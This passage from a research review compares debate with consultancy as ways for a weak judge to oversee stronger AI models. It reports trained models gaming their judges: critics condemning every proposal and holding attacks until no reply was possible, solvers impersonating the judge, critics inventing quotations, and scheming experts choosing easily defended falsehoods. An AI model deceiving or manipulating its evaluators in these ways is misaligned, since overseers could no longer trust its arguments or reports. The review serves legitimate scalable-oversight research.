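We can't attribute all of the last 2 points to rebuttal, because the arguers had different training. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants only to win single consultancies, then reused them in the ensembled and double versions. A consultant that faces no opponent can benefit from tactics that work equally well for either answer, such as confident repetition. These tactics help much less in a debate, where the judge can see that the other side has better evidence.

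The trained models diverged in this way. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before DPO, while consultants used 70% fewer quotations, although the fall was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, was also tested as a judge. It agreed closely with the original judge about which debaters were strongest (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about which consultants were (0.51). Some of what the consultants learned therefore worked mainly on the judge used to train them.

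The false-side arguers weren't equally strong in the two protocols, even though the researchers started from the same model and used similar training. The false-side consultant learned to persuade one particular judge with little evidence, while the false-side debater learned to find quotations that would remain convincing beside the other side's. The debater's skill is more useful in double consultancy, so using consultants trained for single consultancy probably made double consultancy look worse than necessary.

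In a further experiment that comes close to fixing this, the researchers trained new debaters and consultants to give only one speech each. A one-speech debate contains no replies, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy, and only the arguers' training differs. Judge accuracy was the same for both at the start of training. From halfway through, judges were more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last.

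Judges were also as accurate in one-speech debates as in two-speech debates. A one-speech debate is effectively double consultancy with arguers trained for it, so double consultancy did as well as full debate when the training was fair. The gain from rebuttal was too small to detect.

Criticism may still have helped. Both debaters and consultants were told to attack the opposing answer in their first speech, so even double consultancy contained criticism of what an opponent was likely to say. The model was also small, and its replies may have been poor. In one published transcript, a debater's second speech degenerates into repeating the same few words. A stronger model might refute a lie in ways that an 8B model can't.

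### An earlier attempt with Claude

The first attempt to train debaters on this task measured false-side skill more directly but did not test consultancy. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, with the judge's preference for an answer as the reward. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan first checked that the model would argue reasonably for wrong answers instead of refusing.

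Judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as the debaters trained, but the gain came from training the judge on correct answers at the same time. A judge that saw only the question and the two options stayed at about 67%. Training the debaters to persuade didn't, by itself, clearly make the judge more accurate.

Radhakrishnan also rated debaters separately for right and wrong answers, and both further training and best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive. When the debaters differed in strength, judge accuracy depended heavily on which one had the right answer, though the trained judge handled such mismatches better than the untrained one. These results are useful evidence about strong liars in debate, but the study included no consultants, so it can't show whether such liars would have done more damage in consultancy.

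### Trained critics and mathematics problems

Later experiments train a model to produce better answers instead of assigning it an answer to defend. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) used competition mathematics. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a judge decided whether to accept it. In the consultancy baseline, the consultant defended its own solution rather than an assigned wrong one.

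All their runs improved the proposer's accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B as a weak judge, debate did better than consultancy but worse than training with an answer key. With a stronger judge, the protocols were hard to tell apart. The researchers caution that they used one random seed and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

The critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a proposal, so it was the false-side arguer whenever the proposal was correct. Wells and colleagues measured its success indirectly, as the share of correct proposals that the judge rejected. In the longer version of the debate, that share rose during training, and it rose dramatically with the weak judge. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal harshly, for instance by calling it incomplete or not a proof.

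In the longer version, the critic often began by agreeing that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Anyone counting concessions would have recorded the initial agreement as a leak, even though it was part of a successful deception. Concession counts therefore become less reliable once models have trained to win.

Proposals kept improving even as the judge's verdicts got worse, apparently because a good solution was still more likely to be accepted than a bad one, even if the judge rejected most of both. Judge accuracy and the quality of the trained model's answers are therefore different measures of success, and a highly capable false-side critic can lower judge accuracy without ruining the answers.

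Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and their judge held up much better. Their baseline was also a single model defending its own solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the baseline and 77.3% with an answer key. After the peak, accuracy fell with the baseline but not with debate, and they regard this stability as more important than debate's 2-point lead.

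They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable much longer in debate. It combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions, so it doesn't measure false-side skill separately.

The transcripts show that the baseline model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The solver trained in debate didn't develop this habit. So the baseline produced a better false-side arguer than debate did. This difference would be a flaw in a test of fixed arguers, but here it is part of the benefit of debate, because debate training is meant to stop a model from learning to deceive its judge.

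In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also restricted critics that had found a real mistake. The stable result therefore applies to a false-side critic with limited room to argue. When the researchers weakened the judge, even a critic with a word limit learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from the solver made the judge more reliable, so rebuttal may matter more here than it did on QuALITY. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also found that a critic and a rebuttal helped on coding problems, but that optimising the critic did not help significantly more.

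Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed but argued badly, and sometimes let slip remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training removed these remarks, mostly because the solver began ignoring the instruction and solving the problems correctly. Rewarding a model for winning makes it a better liar only if it has to defend the wrong answer, because a model that can choose its answer may win more easily by telling the truth.

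## When the model chooses which answer to defend

A simpler way to avoid reluctance is to let the model argue for the answer it would give anyway. When it is mistaken, it will defend a wrong answer sincerely.

A model that sincerely argues for the wrong answer isn't a full substitute for a capable liar. It may present evidence that a liar who knows the right answer would hide, because it doesn't recognize why that evidence matters.

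### Open consultancy

Roger (2024) proposed the version with one arguer in *Open consultancy*. An expert model picks an answer and justifies it, a non-expert estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the estimate becomes the expert's reward. During training, ordinary consultancy differs only in that a coin toss picks the answer. After training, ordinary consultancy still uses the non-expert's verdict, while open consultancy uses the answer the expert picks.

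Roger wanted the method to work even if the expert is scheming against its supervisors. Let c₁ be how convincing the expert can make the right answer, and c₀ how convincing it can make the wrong one. An expert that maximises its reward and knows both numbers picks the right answer whenever c₁ is greater than c₀, whatever it would prefer the supervisors to believe. The method therefore doesn't require an honest expert, but it does require the right answer to be easier to argue for.

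Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge's reactions are noisy. For example, suppose the case for the right answer scores 60 on average and the case for the wrong one 50, but each score varies independently and unpredictably with a standard deviation of 50. If the noise is normally distributed, the right case scores higher in only about 56% of debates. An expert that has to choose in advance can't predict the noise, so it does best to defend the right answer every time. Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic. One of them is that putting the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either is.

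### Who believes what in open debate

Kenton and colleagues tested both open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model chose, and a copy of the same model has to defend the other answer.

| The model's own answer | Protagonist | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Argues for the truth and believes it | Argues for a falsehood against its belief |
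| Wrong | Argues for a falsehood and believes it | Argues for the truth against its belief |

When the model chooses the right answer, its opponent has to defend an answer it rejects, and its reluctance may help the judge. When the model chooses the wrong answer, the opponent's reluctance weakens the case for the true one, and a concession pushes the judge towards the wrong answer. Wrong choices are therefore a hard test for debate, because the model argues willingly for the false answer and its opponent may not do the same for the true one.

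Kenton and colleagues studied this case by reusing their assigned-role transcripts. They asked the arguer model each question directly and kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. In the debates, they labelled the debater with the matching answer the protagonist. So the arguers were sincere only in the sense that they had been given an answer they would have chosen, and the consultants had still been told to put winning above honesty.

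### What judges did with right and wrong choices

The arguer model, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the right answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of other text questions and 71% of image questions. It chose the wrong answer only about 46, 102 and 37 times, respectively, so the results for wrong choices are much less precise than the rest.

Judges caught the model's wrong choices far more often in open debate than in open consultancy, even though the opponent was arguing against its own belief. When the choice was right, they did somewhat worse in debate. Part of the difference is that judges in debate sided with the model less often whether it was right or wrong, but the drop was much larger when it was wrong.

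Overall accuracy depends on how often the model chooses the right answer. If it does so with probability p, each point of accuracy that debate loses when the model is right cancels p/(1 − p) points gained when it is wrong. This ratio is about 7.3 for the hidden-text tasks, 5.3 for the other text tasks and 2.4 for the image task. Open consultancy was more accurate overall on the hidden-text tasks, where this ratio is highest.

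Kenton and colleagues first released these results in July 2024 with an apparent error. Roger pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. A co-author then checked the code and reported that it seemed to have used the weak judge's answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which transcripts counted as chosen. An arguer selected that way defends the judge's initial answer, which may not be the one it would have chosen itself.

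The correction made open consultancy look better. In the preprint, Kenton and colleagues reported roughly equal accuracy for the two open protocols on tasks without a hidden text. In the conference proceedings, they report equal accuracy only for their strongest judge, while weaker judges are less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy. In both versions, they find that debate is much better at exposing wrong choices.

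In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so it added no information. If it accepted every choice on the hidden-text tasks, it would match the consultant's 88% accuracy. According to the author who found the error, weak judges were about as accurate as the consultant in open consultancy after the code was fixed. A high score in open consultancy therefore mostly reflects what the consultant knows.

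### Sincerity or harder questions

The proceedings version adds a comparison between open and assigned-role consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant defended the right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when the consultant defended the wrong one. Sincere consultants may mislead judges better than reluctant ones do, which would explain this result. Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the questions the model gets wrong in open consultancy are harder than average, while assigned roles don't depend on difficulty.

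The two groups of false-side consultants overlap, because the open ones are a subset of the assigned ones. Let dₛ be the judge's accuracy against false-side consultants who believe their answer, and dᵣ its accuracy against those who don't. Then:

d in assigned-role consultancy = p·dᵣ + (1 − p)·dₛ

d in open consultancy = dₛ

The difference between the protocols is p(dᵣ − dₛ), which slightly understates the difference between the two kinds of consultant. For honest consultants the weights are reversed, because most of them believe their answer even when it is assigned. The difference between protocols is then only 1 − p times the effect of belief. With p at 84%, a 20-point effect of belief would appear as about 17 points on the false side and 3 on the honest side. Since an effect of difficulty would be diluted in the same way, the similar results for honest consultants are not evidence for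 or against sincerity.

Question difficulty is a plausible explanation, since a question that misleads Gemini Pro 1.5 will often mislead a weaker judge too. The wrong options also matter. Kenton and colleagues picked them at random, so one that the model still prefers to the right answer is probably unusually plausible, which would make it easier for any arguer to defend, reluctant or not.

Matching questions on difficulty could help show whether difficulty or sincerity explains the gap between sincere and reluctant false-side consultants. An experimenter could group questions by how likely the unaided judge is to answer correctly, then compare the two kinds of consultant within each group. If the gap disappeared, difficulty would explain it. If it remained, sincerity would become a more likely explanation, though the judge's unaided accuracy doesn't measure how much material a text offers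 for defending the wrong answer.

A tighter test needs two models that disagree about a question. Both would defend the wrong answer to the same judge, so only the arguers and their beliefs would differ. One model might be more persuasive than the other, but including questions on which their beliefs were reversed would balance that out. A single model can't provide this comparison, because it either believes the wrong answer to a given question or doesn't.

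If sincerity explains the gap, assigned-role experiments have overestimated how well judges resist wrong advice, probably in both debate and consultancy. The effect on the debate gain could still be small. With the trained arguers in Arnesen and colleagues' study, debate led consultancy by 9 points whether or not the model preferred the wrong answer.

### A critic that is free to agree

In open debate, the opponent must still disagree with the protagonist, so when the protagonist is right, the opponent has to argue for an answer the model rejects. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose which answer to defend, even if they chose the same one. Elasky and colleagues tested a protocol of this kind in 2026. A proposer writes and defends a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model that can see the whole problem, labels the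 solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, with the same proposer and solution but no critic.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and produces a grid of coloured cells. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid is correct if it matches the answer exactly. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. For incorrect solutions, F1 combines precision, the share of solutions the judge labels incorrect that really are, with recall, the share of all incorrect solutions that the judge labels incorrect. The score for correct solutions works the same way.

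| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate gain in macro-F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | −3.4 to 3.1 |

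No model had to defend an answer it rejected, so forced, half-hearted lying can't explain the three large gains. Many of the proposers' answers were still wrong. These models solved between 61% and 74% of the problems when working alone.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic and judge were about equally good at it. The judges in those pairings also did less of their own checking after a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had verified the solution itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

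Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one case where a critic's objection led the judge to reject a faulty program and one where it didn't. In the first, the program had to build a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes, but its test for impossible requests was too weak. The judge approved the program after trying the sample inputs. The critic pointed out that the sum must be at least 2n − 1 for a tree with n nodes, so a request for three nodes and a sum of 3 can't be met. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program broke when the input was 0, but the gpt-oss judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code didn't contain.

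The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, and judges scored within 3 points of the critic's own agree-or-disagree decisions. This looks more like getting a second opinion from a stronger model than watching a debate. But the second opinion had to check the same solution. When Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend their own solution, one Qwen judge did no better than with a single consultant and the other did significantly worse.

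The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its prompt. The researchers varied both for the first Qwen pairing:

| Judge | Judge prompt | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 points |

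Debate scores hardly moved, and the last gain isn't statistically significant. Under the original prompt, judges had to treat a proposer's defence of its own work as biased and construct their own check. As a result, the smaller judge rejected many correct solutions when no critic was present. In the simple model, the prompt lowered h, so half of the original 14 points came from the judge being too suspicious in the baseline. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pairing.

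### The dispute over the baseline

Roger argues that debate researchers should replace ordinary consultancy with open consultancy, because it is simpler than debate and usually better than the version with a coin toss.

Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with GPT-4-Turbo, objected that Roger's argument assumes c₁ is greater than c₀. A non-expert may find a lone argument that √3 is rational just as plausible as a lone argument that it is irrational. In consultancy, the judge could give each answer 90%, but in debate the two probabilities must add up to 1, so the judge has to compare the arguments. If the false answer is easier to defend, a scheming model in open consultancy can pick it every time, whereas a coin toss assigns the right answer half the time.

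Roger replied that debate will probably work better for very capable models, largely because how arguments interact matters, but that experiments are needed to find out when this begins and on which tasks. He had already argued that anyone who knows the judge can't tell good justifications from bad on a question should decide it at random instead of consulting an AI.

The mathematics training in the previous section offers some evidence for Khan's side. The baseline was in effect a trained open consultant, whose accuracy eventually fell as it learned to impersonate the judge. The truth seems to have been easier to defend early in training, but it lost that advantage once the model found better ways to persuade.

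In another reply to Roger's post, a researcher who had used the 50% rule in earlier experiments said it was meant for comparing methods of supervision, not for getting answers in practice. The fair comparison for open consultancy, the researcher said, is a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. The researcher added that judges may start deferring to a model once it is usually right. Concentrating supervision on the model's errors would prevent that, but would also bring the odds that the model is right back towards 50%. Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. For people who want answers from an untrusted expert, he still thinks debate should have to beat open consultancy.

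Much of this disagreement is about how to weight the model's right and wrong choices. Open consultancy weights them by how often the model makes them. On the hidden-text tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time and the wrong one 12% of the time, and open consultancy did better than open debate. Weighting right and wrong choices equally, as the 50% rule does, would probably put debate ahead, because debate's gain over consultancy on wrong choices was larger than its loss on right ones.
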